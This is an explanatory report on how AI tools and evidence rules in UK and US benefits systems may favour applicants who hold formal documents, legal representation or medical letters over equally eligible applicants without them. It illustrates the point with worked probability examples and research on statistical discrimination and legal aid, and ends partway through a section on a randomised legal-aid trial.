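# Documentation privilege in AI-assisted administrative and benefits decisions

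## What documents do in a benefits decision and where AI is used

Public bodies that pay benefits decide whether a person qualifies largely from a file. They now use AI for some of that work, including sorting post, comparing records and choosing which claims to check. These tools may favour applicants who have formal papers or professional backing over equally eligible applicants who have neither. There are few direct tests of this on benefits claims. Much of the public information about the UK's tools comes from short official records and answers to Parliament, which describe what a tool does but do not measure whether it favours applicants with documents.

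In an invented example, Denise, a former school cook, claims Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales. She has inflammatory arthritis, cannot stand long enough to make a meal and needs help to dress. In one version, her file holds a report from a hospital rheumatologist and a letter from a lawyer that sets her difficulties against the legal criteria. In the other, it holds only her handwritten questionnaire. Her condition is the same in both, so the correct decision is too. If her claim succeeds with the first file but fails, takes longer or draws more questions with the second, the difference is due to the documents.

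Documentation privilege is the advantage an applicant gains from having formal documents or backing, compared with an equally eligible applicant without them. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established research term, and is unrelated to the legal privilege that keeps a lawyer's papers confidential. The advantage has two parts, excess weight and unequal access.

Excess weight is any influence a document has on a decision beyond what it adds to the evidence that the applicant qualifies. A rheumatologist who has examined Denise's hands knows something the caseworker does not, so the report should influence the decision somewhat. Any further influence from the hospital letterhead is excess weight, as is any effect of a lawyer's letter that only restates the questionnaire. Unequal access means that some eligible applicants are less able than others to obtain a document, whatever weight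 the decision-maker gives it. A caseworker could weigh every document correctly and still refuse the second Denise, because no specialist ever saw her. Recalibrating a tool can reduce excess weight, but it will not help her see a specialist.

The backing for a claim also varies. A formal record is an entry or document that an institution makes in its ordinary work, such as a payslip, a hospital note or a tax record. Decision-makers trust it partly because nobody wrote it to win the claim. A doctor or social worker writes a professional letter on request, with the claim in mind. A representative (a lawyer, adviser or advocate who acts for the applicant) may add no new facts, but knows which facts matter under the criteria and will keep asking the hospital for the report.

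People lack documents for ordinary reasons. Cash work leaves no payslips. Someone sleeping rough loses papers and has no address where replacements can be sent. A migrant's records may be in another country and another language. An applicant without a regular doctor has nobody who knows their condition well enough to describe it, and some applicants cannot pay when a clinic or lawyer charges a fee. Several of these reasons can easily apply to the same person.

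### Burden and standard of proof

The outcome of Denise's second file depends first on two legal rules. The burden of proof determines who loses if the facts remain unproved, and the standard of proof determines how sure the decision maker must be. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sets out both in the guide its decision makers use in 2026. The burden is initially on the claimant. The standard is the balance of probability, meaning that a fact is established if it is more likely true than not, which is far below the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". But the department also tells staff that they cannot give a claimant the benefit of the doubt and that there is no presumption in the claimant's favour. So if the evidence makes it equally likely that Denise does or does not have difficulty dressing, she loses on that point.

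Neither rule requires documents. No rule of law requires claimants to corroborate their own account, and the same guide describes a claimant's statement as often the best evidence and sometimes the only evidence. Staff must do as much as possible to bring evidence to light, and must trace information that the department can get and the claimant cannot. Yet DWP also tells staff, in its instructions on collecting evidence, that documentary evidence "carries the most weight and is preferred". The instructions make one exception, for claimants whose relationship ended because of domestic violence. Documents will often be difficult or impossible for them to get, so staff may reasonably accept what they say. With this exception, DWP acknowledges that access to documents is unequal, but only for one group. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a person who lost everything in an eviction, but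 the exception does not cover them.

DWP staff are generally meant to rank direct evidence above indirect evidence and hearsay. Denise's account of her own mornings is direct evidence, and a lawyer's letter repeating it is hearsay. Her questionnaire should carry more weight because it is closer to the facts, but the letter may carry more because of its documentary form. Her questionnaire is also a written statement, but DWP's examples of documentary evidence are certificates and wage slips. DWP leaves staff to judge the weight of evidence in the circumstances of each case, and in doing so they can give a document too much weight.

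Two of the guide's worked examples show how much can depend on a record. In the first, a man claims Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people, and declares £20,000 in capital. Four weeks after being refused, he claims again and says he has spent it all. Because he can produce no evidence of the spending, the decision maker concludes that he still has the money. In the second, a woman says she reported a rise in maintenance payments in a letter that nobody can find, and she has no copy. She says the letter also mentioned her son leaving home. The decision maker believes her because the department's files show that it adjusted her award for his departure at about the right time.

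Evidence can matter even where nobody doubts the claimant. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives an estimate of £3.7 billion for "unfulfilled eligibility" in 2025–26, the amount that people on benefits missed because of their own errors. The auditor treats the lower payments as lawful because claimants have no legal right to the higher amount until they report a change or supply the evidence that legislation requires. The estimate covers all kinds of claimant error and excludes people who receive nothing, so it does not measure how much people lose because of missing documents.

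Scotland applies the same standard of proof but treats documents differently. In *Balance of probabilities*, part of its guide to the benefit that adults there claim instead of PIP, Social Security Scotland tells staff to start from "a position of trust". The agency goes further in its *Child Disability Payment decision making guide*, where it tells staff not to use supporting information to prove or disprove what an individual has told them, and to explore gaps instead of reading them as signs that the account is inaccurate. Under that approach, the second Denise's missing report would be a reason to phone her. Guidance is weak evidence of what caseworkers do, but it shows that a benefits authority can keep the balance of probabilities without ranking documents first.

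### Where AI enters the claim

Under the process described in DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, Denise returns her questionnaire, an assessment provider gathers further evidence and writes a report, and a case manager reviews everything and decides the claim. Software could perform five tasks in such a process: reading documents, checking databases, ranking cases, summarising the file or recommending a result, and drafting questions and letters. There are documented UK examples of the first three, but they come mostly from benefits other than PIP, so Denise's path through them here is a composite.

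The software can also be a fixed rule, a statistical score or a language model. A fixed rule applies a condition that somebody wrote in advance, such as raising a flag whenever declared wages differ from the tax record. A statistical score comes from a model that has learned patterns in past cases and estimates a probability for a new one. A language model is trained on text and processes the words themselves. Each could favour documents in a different way. A rule that requires a payslip states that requirement explicitly, so anyone who can see the rule can object to it. A score can reflect whatever correlated with past outcomes, including earlier caseworkers' preference for documents. A language model receives both the consultant's report and Denise's own sentences as text, and how much each should count may not be written down anywhere.

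In the UK, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers in making benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for those decisions, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel* (2025). However, Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), said in July 2025 that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). The same month, a DWP spokesperson told Computer Weekly that staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment and look at all available evidence (*DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*). If that is right, any documentation privilege from AI must work indirectly, through which material reaches staff, in what order and with what labels.

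#### Reading documents

At this stage, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to identify medical conditions in applications for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Applicants type their condition into a free-text box, and the software matches it to the department's list of conditions. From July 2020 the software compared spellings. It matched chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure, and a partly amputated foot to partial sight. Only 35% of matches were right, according to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, an official record from February 2025. Developers then introduced a small language model that represents each phrase as 384 numbers, with similar meanings close together, and returns the nearest condition on the list. It matched 87% of 360 real entries correctly, and the department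 puts the later monthly average at 91.4%. The model does not generate text, and an agent checks each match and decides the claim.

Even so, the first Denise can copy her diagnosis from the rheumatologist's report, while the second may type that her hands seize up and she can't grip. DWP gives one accuracy figure for all entries, so outsiders cannot tell whether accuracy is lower for plain descriptions than for medical names. The department considered a drop-down list of conditions but rejected it because people who could not find their condition might think they were not entitled.

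DWP scans about 25,000 posted documents a day that fall outside its automatic handling rules, broadly everything except its own forms, according to its November 2025 record *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. Software converts handwriting to machine-readable text and removes personal details. A language model called BART then checks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide risk and domestic abuse, and trained staff receive a daily list of people who may need help. A letter with no such signs gets one of nine subject labels, such as change of address, and staff pass it to the right team.

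DWP states that this system neither makes nor influences decisions on entitlement, which fairly describes the labels. But a specialist's report that Denise posted separately from her form might well pass through it, and a wrong label could delay the report's arrival on her file. Testing before launch was modest, using at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. Staff then checked the output by hand each day in a controlled live setting.

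Another model analyses the messages that Universal Credit claimants send through their online accounts. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes how it predicts from the wording whether a message may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent ones sooner. This is a triage tool, meaning a system that ranks or sorts cases before a full decision, and it can move a message up the queue based on the claimant's words alone, without supporting documents.

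#### Checking databases

Data matching compares a claimant's declarations with records held by the department or another public body. Counsel lists it among the tools that DWP uses to find fraud and error. The comparison can run on fixed rules, without machine learning. For Denise, a payroll record could confirm when she stopped working at the school. If she had cooked for cash in a café instead, her file would be thin, meaning it would contain few formal records, and the check could not help her because there would be nothing to match.

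The department also does not always use the records it holds. In some cases it blames claimants for misreporting income from other benefits even though its own records show what they receive. The National Audit Office has criticised this practice since 2018–19. The department estimates that, across the benefits it measured, it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 through failures to take income from other benefits into account.

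#### Ranking cases

The best-documented score concerns advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can request before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, mixed with a control group. The staff member does not see the risk rating or know that a model made the referral, which is a sensible precaution against deferring to the score. The department found the model about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. Legitimate requests that the model flagged took a median of one day longer than those approved automatically.

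By April 2026, the department had conceded that its Universal Credit anti-fraud model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and needed retraining, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The model could still do better than random selection, but that is a low bar. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found "minimal concerns" about bias, which campaigners dispute. Outsiders cannot tell whether having few documents on file raises a claim's score, because the department describes the inputs only as claim characteristics and withholds further detail.

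A newer use of AI concerns Targeted Case Reviews, which Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes as checks on Universal Credit claims that the department thinks may be overpaid or underpaid. Selection matters because claimants under review are asked for documents. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's summary from July 2025, describes the department demanding these documents with minimal explanation. A claimant who has bank statements and a tenancy agreement can respond quickly, but one who rents a room informally may have nothing to send.

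The department's account of how it picks these cases has changed. In December 2024, Western told Parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select them (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). Big Brother Watch wrote the following summer that automation was helping to choose people for review. Both statements might be true if the automation applied fixed rules, since Western had denied only risk scoring. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department is testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

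The closest official statement came four weeks earlier and does not mention the trial. In an answer to Parliament on 22 October, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it listed the extension of Targeted Case Reviews among its measures against fraud and error. This is consistent with the trial, because a review checks whether an award is accurate, and a model could choose cases for review without sending any of them directly to fraud investigators. For now, the evidence for the trial is the press report.

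#### Summarising, recommending and drafting

None of the DWP tools described so far summarises a claimant's evidence or recommends an award. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, surveys the department's experiments and highlights two uses of AI: keeping child maintenance payments flowing and producing staff training materials. A tool that summarises evidence or recommends awards may still exist. A minister counted 58 automations in March 2025, 38 of them active, and Counsel cautioned that the full extent of the department's use is not public. Of nine automated welfare tools on a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, six were rated "low transparency".

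A language model would have most to do with the content of documents in these last stages. A one-paragraph summary of Denise's file has to leave things out. In the first version it might open with the consultant's diagnosis, and in the second with a note that she supplied no medical evidence, which the case manager would read before anything she wrote about getting dressed. Drafting raises the same problem, because a letter asking for medical evidence gives the second Denise nothing she can answer, while she could answer in detail if the letter asked what happens when she tries to fasten a button.

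## How much a document, or its absence, should count: a worked calculation

A summary that opens by noting that Denise sent no medical evidence is accurate. How much this should count against her depends on how often people who qualify also send none, and that information is not in her file.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to use that information. It is simplest when written in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so an even chance is odds of 1.

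odds of eligibility after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a piece of evidence, or its absence, occurs among eligible than among ineligible applicants. For a missing document it is

P(no document | eligible) / P(no document | ineligible)

where P(no document | eligible) means the share of eligible people who have no document. If the ratio is 1, the gap in the file is uninformative. If it is close to zero, the gap is close to conclusive against the applicant.

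### Two groups and one missing letter

Suppose the 1,000 people in group A see a hospital specialist and the 1,000 people in group B have no regular doctor. Half of each group qualifies for a benefit. In group A, 90% of eligible people and 30% of ineligible people have a supporting letter. In group B, the figures are 40% and 10%. The ineligible people with letters are not necessarily dishonest, since a person can be ill and still not meet the criteria.

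| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with a letter | 450 | 200 |
| Eligible, without a letter | 50 | 300 |
| Ineligible, with a letter | 150 | 50 |
| Ineligible, without a letter | 350 | 450 |
| Likelihood ratio of a missing letter | 10/70 = 0.14 | 60/90 = 0.67 |
| Chance of eligibility without a letter | 12.5% | 40% |
| Chance of eligibility with a letter | 75% | 80% |

A missing letter is strong evidence against eligibility in group A but weak evidence in group B. A model that pools the groups finds 350 eligible people among the 1,150 without letters, so it gives all 1,150 the same chance of being eligible, about 30%. That is too high for people in A and ten percentage points too low for people in B. The ten-point shortfall is the excess weight the model gives to the missing letter in B.

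The error can change a result once other evidence comes in. Suppose a caseworker phones a claimant in group B, who gives answers that are twice as common among eligible as among ineligible people, whether or not they have letters. These answers double the odds of eligibility, so the correct chance rises from 40% to 57%, but the pooled model's figure rises only to 47%. An authority that approves claims above 50% would wrongly refuse this one if it used the pooled model.

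Without the phone call, though, correcting the model doesn't change any decisions. Under a 50% threshold, everyone with a letter passes and everyone without one fails, whether the model pools the groups or separates them. Because access to letters is unequal, 90% of eligible people in A are approved, compared with 40% in B. False denial, the refusal of a claim from someone who meets the criteria, affects 50 people in A and 300 in B. Each of those 300 refusals is defensible on the evidence in the file, since a person in B without a letter is more likely than not to be ineligible.

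### What a missing reply meant in practice

Authorities seldom know these rates because they rarely check whether the people they turned away were eligible. School districts in the United States ask a sample of families who receive free or reduced-price meals to document their income and household size, and they end the benefit if a family does not reply. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Study of Nonresponse to the School Meals Application Verification Process* (2021) checked the eligibility of such families in 20 large urban districts. On average, 44% of the sampled households lost the benefit for not responding. Researchers surveyed 778 of the non-responding households and judged 63% of them eligible.

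Among households that responded, 71% kept some benefit. Combining these averages gives a likelihood ratio for non-response of roughly 0.8, so non-response should have lowered the odds of eligibility by only about a fifth, but the districts treated it as conclusive. The ratio is approximate because the districts determined eligibility for responders, while the figure for non-responders comes from the survey, and because the sample of districts was not random. But most non-responders said they had understood the request and tried to answer it. The most common reason for failing, given by 28%, was that they thought they had already answered.

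The documents still gave some evidence of eligibility. By the survey's measure, 17% of the households whose benefits stayed the same after they sent documents were ineligible, compared with 37% of those that sent none. The districts could reasonably have treated a missing response as a reason to review a household again, and families who lost meals could reapply with proof of income.

A similar problem may be developing in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nebraska introduced new federal work requirements eight months early, and *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reported that enrollees there were losing coverage because of the paperwork.

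### Thin files and noisy readings

A letter is either in the file or missing from it, but much evidence comes in degrees. Someone reads a file and forms an impression of how severe the claimant's needs are, and that impression is less reliable when the file is thin. The usual way to allow for this is a weighted average:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The signal is the reading from this file. The weight w is the variance of real need divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, so it lies between 0 and 1. With a full file, w is close to 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the claimant's own evidence, while a thin file lowers w and moves the estimate towards the average.

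Suppose average need is 50, the threshold for an award is 60, and two claimants' files both give a reading of 70. For the fuller file, w = 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66, and the claim succeeds. For the thin file, w = 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58, and the claim fails. The claimant with the fuller file needs a reading of only 62.5 to reach the threshold, but the claimant with the thin file needs 75. If true need has a standard deviation of 10, a person whose true need is 70 gets the award about 93% of the time with the fuller file and 34% of the time with the thin one.

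The economist Edmund Phelps first made this argument in 1972, about employers who see an imperfect test of a worker's skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe the case where two groups are equally skilled on average but the test is noisier for one of them. High scorers from that group earn less than high scorers from the other, and low scorers earn more. Economists call this statistical discrimination because it arises when employers make their best guess from poor information, even without prejudice. A later survey, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), describes identical populations that fare differently solely because they have different means of communicating their talents, a description that would fit documentation privilege well.

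In Phelps's model, the gains and losses cancel out, so the two groups earn the same on average. A benefits decision is harsher because a claimant with an estimate of 58 receives nothing, rather than slightly less than one with 66. Scarcity makes this worse. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which one group can send employers more signals than the other. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that the better-documented group gets every job approaches certainty. This model fits a waiting list for social housing better than a benefit available to everyone who qualifies.

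Evidence on the size of the effect comes from lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records for 50 million Americans to study how well a common credit score predicts default. They measured the chance that the score ranks a person who later defaults as riskier than a person who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. That chance was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. In their model of mortgage lending, the standard deviation of the noise in the score was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

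They then tried to fix the score, but neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal influence in a single model narrowed the gap in accuracy more than slightly. Making the score equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by about half, but that requires better underlying data. Mortgage default differs from benefit eligibility, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to benefits decisions, though the limit on modelling probably applies there too, because no training method can recover facts that nobody recorded.

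Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, argues for collecting more data about the applicants who lose out, which she calls "affirmative information". She also warns that deleting sensitive details from the data generally does not remove the disparity and may increase it. Her theorem, also about lending, concerns groups whose average outcomes differ, so it does not strictly cover groups A and B, which have the same rate of eligibility, but the remedy still works for them. Suppose the authority interviews everyone in B who has no letter, and 80% of the eligible and 20% of the ineligible do well. A good interview raises the chance of eligibility from 40% to 73%. Approving those people adds 240 of the 300 eligible claimants who had lost out, along with 90 ineligible ones. In B overall, 88% of eligible and 28% of ineligible people are now approved, almost the same as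 A's 90% and 30%.

### When silence is bad news

A caseworker may suspect that a missing report counts against Denise's claim, reasoning that she would have sent it if it helped. DWP's example of the man who could not show how he had spent £20,000 relies on much the same reasoning.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a formal version of this argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagines a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If reporting a fact costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

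Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, explains the steps with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, those who stay silent average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now look worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The average among the silent students drops to 2.45, more of them reveal their grades, and so on until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent.

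The chain depends on disclosure being free and on everyone having something to disclose. If disclosing costs money, the chain stops early. If a certified transcript costs a student the equivalent of a quarter of a grade point, then under the equation in Smith's lecture, students below 2.5 do not submit one, because they would gain less than it costs. A missing transcript still lowers the estimate of a student's grades, but to an average of 2.25 instead of the minimum of 2.0. A clinic's fee could have the same effect on benefits claimants, except that some cannot pay it whatever they stand to gain.

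*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers theories of why company managers keep quiet even when disclosure would not harm the business. In the one that Smith presents, a manager may have no information and no credible way to prove that, so investors cannot tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news. Missing evidence should count less when more people lack that evidence. If 10% of the students have no transcript, the model's equation implies that an employer should read silence as a grade of about 2.48. If half have none, the figure is 2.83, close to the overall average of 3.0.

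The likelihood ratio differs between documents, so the inference from a missing document should too. Most people with £20,000 have a bank account that shows where it went, so a caseworker can infer a good deal from a missing statement. They can infer much less from a missing rheumatology report if the claimant has waited a year for a referral. But even when the inference is perfectly fair, a student with a grade of 3.8 and no transcript is estimated at 2.83, almost a full point below her real grade.

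*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in laboratory games disclosed good information and withheld bad, and that many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen unless they received repeated feedback. The senders had information and chose to hide it, as in Milgrom's situation but not Denise's. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that every caseworker is too harsh on an empty file.

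### Learning from past decisions

The models in the example estimate eligibility, but a model that an authority trains on its own past approvals estimates how likely a caseworker was to approve a similar claim. Suppose that caseworkers had approved everyone in groups A and B with a letter and refused everyone without one. The training data would contain 850 approvals with letters and 1,150 refusals without. A model trained on these data would give a claimant without a letter almost no chance of approval, although 350 of the 1,150 were eligible. For such claimants in B, the estimate would be roughly zero instead of the correct 40%.

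An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the mistake, because developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded decisions in past cases they held back, and here the two would match perfectly. Adding more past cases would not help either, because they would repeat the same treatment of letters. How far this happens in a real tool depends on how strict earlier caseworkers were. An authority could find that out by reinvestigating a sample of refusals.

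Training a model on later outcomes instead of past decisions solves only part of the problem. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays a mortgage only if it grants the mortgage. To work around this, Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected mortgage applicants handled other debts, such as car loans, and studied borrowers who were narrowly accepted when banks loosened their lending before regulatory inspections. Refused benefits claims have no obvious equivalent to these other debts. The closest is the school meals survey, in which researchers visited or phoned families whom the districts had already cut off and reassessed their eligibility. Successful appeals also correct the record, but only for people who appeal.

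Past refusals can also leave people with less documentation for future applications. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who cannot get credit now have less credit history later, and they suggest calling this cycle "credit score hysteresis". A claimant who loses one benefit may likewise lack the award letter that would have helped with the next application.

### The case for strict proof

Approving all 750 people in group B who lack letters would pay the 300 who qualify, but also 450 who do not. At an invented £5,000 a year each, the authority would spend £1.5 million a year on eligible people and £2.25 million on ineligible ones, public money it could have spent on people who certainly qualify.

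Fraud and error cause large losses. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that they led to £9.9 billion in overpayments in Great Britain in the year ending 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) attributes £6.8 billion of this to fraud, although the department's definition requires only a suspicion of fraudulent intent. According to the NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the overpayment rate rose substantially during the pandemic and has generally fallen since, but in 2024–25 it was still above its pre-pandemic level.

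Requiring strict proof can also make decisions more consistent. If everyone must produce a certificate, two caseworkers will usually reach the same answer, and a claimant who is refused for lacking one knows what to get. Without that rule, staff must decide whom to believe. A fluent claimant may then do better than a hesitant one with greater needs, which would replace one unfair advantage with another.

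The best argument for strictness, though, is that the percentages in the example depend on the incentives the authority creates. Many people in group A have letters because the authority asks for them. If it stopped asking, fewer eligible people would get them, and claimants with damaging reports would leave them out, so the authority would lose an easy way to tell the two apart. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) goes further, with a model in which the person who receives the evidence does at least as well, and sometimes better, when certification carries some cost for the sender.

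These arguments are persuasive where people can get the document. An incentive can prompt Denise to ask her rheumatologist for a letter, but it wouldn't help if she had never seen a rheumatologist. The gain from costly certification goes to the recipient and does not help an applicant who cannot afford the fee.

Strict proof also needs documents that are hard to fake. In Florida, the Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Fake Documents To Exploit Public Assistance Programs* (2026) describes people who advertised on Instagram and Facebook and charged applicants for fake pay stubs, leases and benefit statements. If forgery raised the share of group A's ineligible people who have letters from 30% to 60%, a letter would imply a 60% chance of eligibility instead of 75%. AI is making forgery cheaper. According to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*, the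 insurer Aviva has reported more claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance. Buying a convincing letter may be easier for a determined fraudster than getting a real one is for an honest claimant in group B.

How strict to be also depends on how bad each mistake is. A threshold of 50% does the least harm if paying an ineligible person is as serious as refusing an eligible one. If a wrongful refusal is twice as serious, that threshold falls to one in three. People without letters would then pass in B, where their chance of qualifying is 40%, but not in A, where it is 12.5%. A pooled model would give them all a 30% chance, so they would all be refused. UK decision makers cannot lower the threshold for an award in this way, because they must decide on the balance of probability. But the authority can set a lower threshold for deciding whom to phone,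 and a 40% chance that Denise qualifies is ample reason to phone her.

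## What lawyers, advocates and medical evidence change in human decisions

If caseworkers have given lawyers' letters too much weight, an AI model trained on their past decisions could learn to do the same. The best evidence on the effect of having a representative comes from benefits claims in the United States. It suggests that representation gets some people an award much sooner, but it is much less certain whether it affects their chances of getting one.

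### Why a simple comparison misleads

Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays a monthly benefit to former workers whose medical condition stops them working. An examiner in a state agency makes the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The examiner first checks whether the condition meets the Listing of Impairments, a long technical document describing conditions that qualify automatically. If it doesn't, the examiner considers whether someone of the claimant's age, education and work history could still do a job. Claimants who lose can appeal to a judge, but appealing brings the total time to nearly two years on average.

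Most claimants have a representative by the time they reach a judge, but few used to have one at the start. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied 7.4 million claims filed between 2010 and 2014 and followed appeals through 2018. About 12% of claimants had a representative from a law firm at the first stage. Most of these were lawyers, and the rest were trained non-lawyers. They worked for a share of the claimant's back pay, up to $6,000, and earned nothing if the claim failed.

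Claimants with a representative were only 0.7 percentage points more likely to get an award at the first stage than similar claimants without one. However, the two groups bring different cases. Only 6% of terminally ill claimants had a representative, compared with 17% of those with back problems. Terminally ill people usually get a quick award without help, which leaves little or no back pay to cover a representative's fee. Back pain is harder to prove, so more people look for help. Representatives therefore tend to start with claims that examiners often refuse, so the small difference in award rates probably understates how much they help.

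Case selection can also make representatives look more effective than they are. The US Government Accountability Office found that claimants with a representative at their hearing were about three times as likely to win as those without one. But a lawyer who turns away weak cases will win often even if she contributes little. Researchers can adjust for age and diagnosis, which are in the official records, but not for everything a lawyer learns in a first interview.

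### Using local law firms as an instrument

To get around this, Hoynes and colleagues looked to the market for appeals for something that affected who had a representative but not how strong the claims were. The share of SSDI appeals that succeeded fell from 79% in 2008 to 55% in 2017, which cut representatives' income, and some firms began looking for work at the first stage. Firms that already handled many appeals in an area had the most to lose there, so a claimant's chance of having a representative from the start depended partly on how many local appeals those firms had handled the month before.

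Economists call such a variable an instrument. In an invented example, 14% of claimants have a representative where law firms are prominent and 10% where they are not, and the award rates are 33% and 32%. If nothing else differs between the areas, the four extra points of representation produced one extra point of awards:

effect of a representative = difference in awards / difference in representation = 1 / 4 = 25 percentage points

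The real calculation uses separate market shares for large, medium and small firms. It also adjusts for diagnosis, age, month and the state office that handled the claim.

This works only if the firms' market share affects awards through representation alone. If firms had expanded where claims were getting stronger, for example, the estimate would be too high. The researchers found no overall rise in applications where firms were more prominent. They also tested whether the market shares predicted 12 details of the claims that should have been unrelated, such as how well claimants read English. Four of the 36 results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Three of those four concerned the day of the week people applied, so the test is fairly reassuring.

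The estimates apply to the roughly 10% of applicants whose use of a representative depended on the local market. Another 8% would have had one anywhere, and 82% would not have had one even where firms were most prominent. The 10% were better off than most. Of these applicants, 32% had also applied for the means-tested disability benefit, compared with 53% of all applicants, and fewer had left school without a diploma. The results may therefore not apply well to the poorest claimants, who probably have the least documentation.

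### Awards that came sooner

The table compares the simple difference, adjusted for recorded characteristics, with the instrument-based estimate. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Simple difference | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award at the first stage | +0.7 points | +23 points | 0 to +46 |
| Award for a listed condition | −1 point | +20 points | +8 to +32 |
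| Refusal for insufficient evidence | +0.4 points | +10 points | +3 to +18 |
| Appeal to a judge | +27 points | −45 points | −81 to −10 |
| Total time | +17 days | −316 days | −613 to −20 |
| Final award, including appeals | +5 points | −14 points | −46 to +17 |

Across all claims, 32% succeeded at the first stage. But the estimate applies to people with weaker prospects, only about 15% of whom would have succeeded without a representative. With one, about 38% would have succeeded, an increase of 23 percentage points.

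Nearly all of the increase came from awards for listed conditions. Someone with a severe mental illness may not know that it meets a listing or which records would prove it, but a representative does. Without help, the same claimant might lose at first and win before a judge a year or two later. That fits the fall in total time of 316 days, which is as long as the average claim took from start to finish. A fall that large makes sense only if these claimants would otherwise have gone through long appeals.

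Hoynes and colleagues conclude that representatives brought forward awards that were already due. If representatives had been persuading examiners to approve people who did not qualify, the final number of awards should have risen, because many of those people would otherwise have lost before a judge. The researchers detected no such rise. Earlier awards also saved the agency considerable money, since a hearing cost about three times as much as a first decision.

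The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is less precise than the headline figures suggest. The range for final awards runs from a fall of 46 points to a rise of 17, which is wide enough to allow for many undeserved awards or many eligible people giving up. When the researchers combined the three market shares into one, the effects on first-stage awards and total time became smaller and less certain. The increase in awards for listed conditions and the fall in appeals were more robust to this change.

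Results also varied by condition. For claimants with mental impairments, having a representative raised first-stage awards by an estimated 79 points. For those with back problems, the increase was only four points and could easily have been zero. For those with other musculoskeletal conditions, which would probably include Denise's arthritis, there was almost no gain at the first stage and final awards fell by 29 points, probably because representatives who had lost at the first stage saw little chance of a fee and did not appeal. Hoynes and colleagues calculate that claimants in these last two groups would be better off waiting until the appeal to hire someone.

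Even where representatives did not change the final decision to award benefits, they could affect how much a claimant received. They got the agency to accept earlier disability start dates, which increased the claimant's back pay and therefore their own fee. An equally disabled person who applied alone might have received less because they did not know that the date mattered.

### A lottery for legal help

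A randomised trial avoids the problem of selection because it assigns help at random. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, ran one with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a law office run by students under supervision. The bureau could not help everyone in the Boston area who called about an unemployment benefit appeal, so the researchers used a lottery to choose whom to offer help. Of 207 claimants, 78 were offered help and 129 were given the phone numbers of other organisations.

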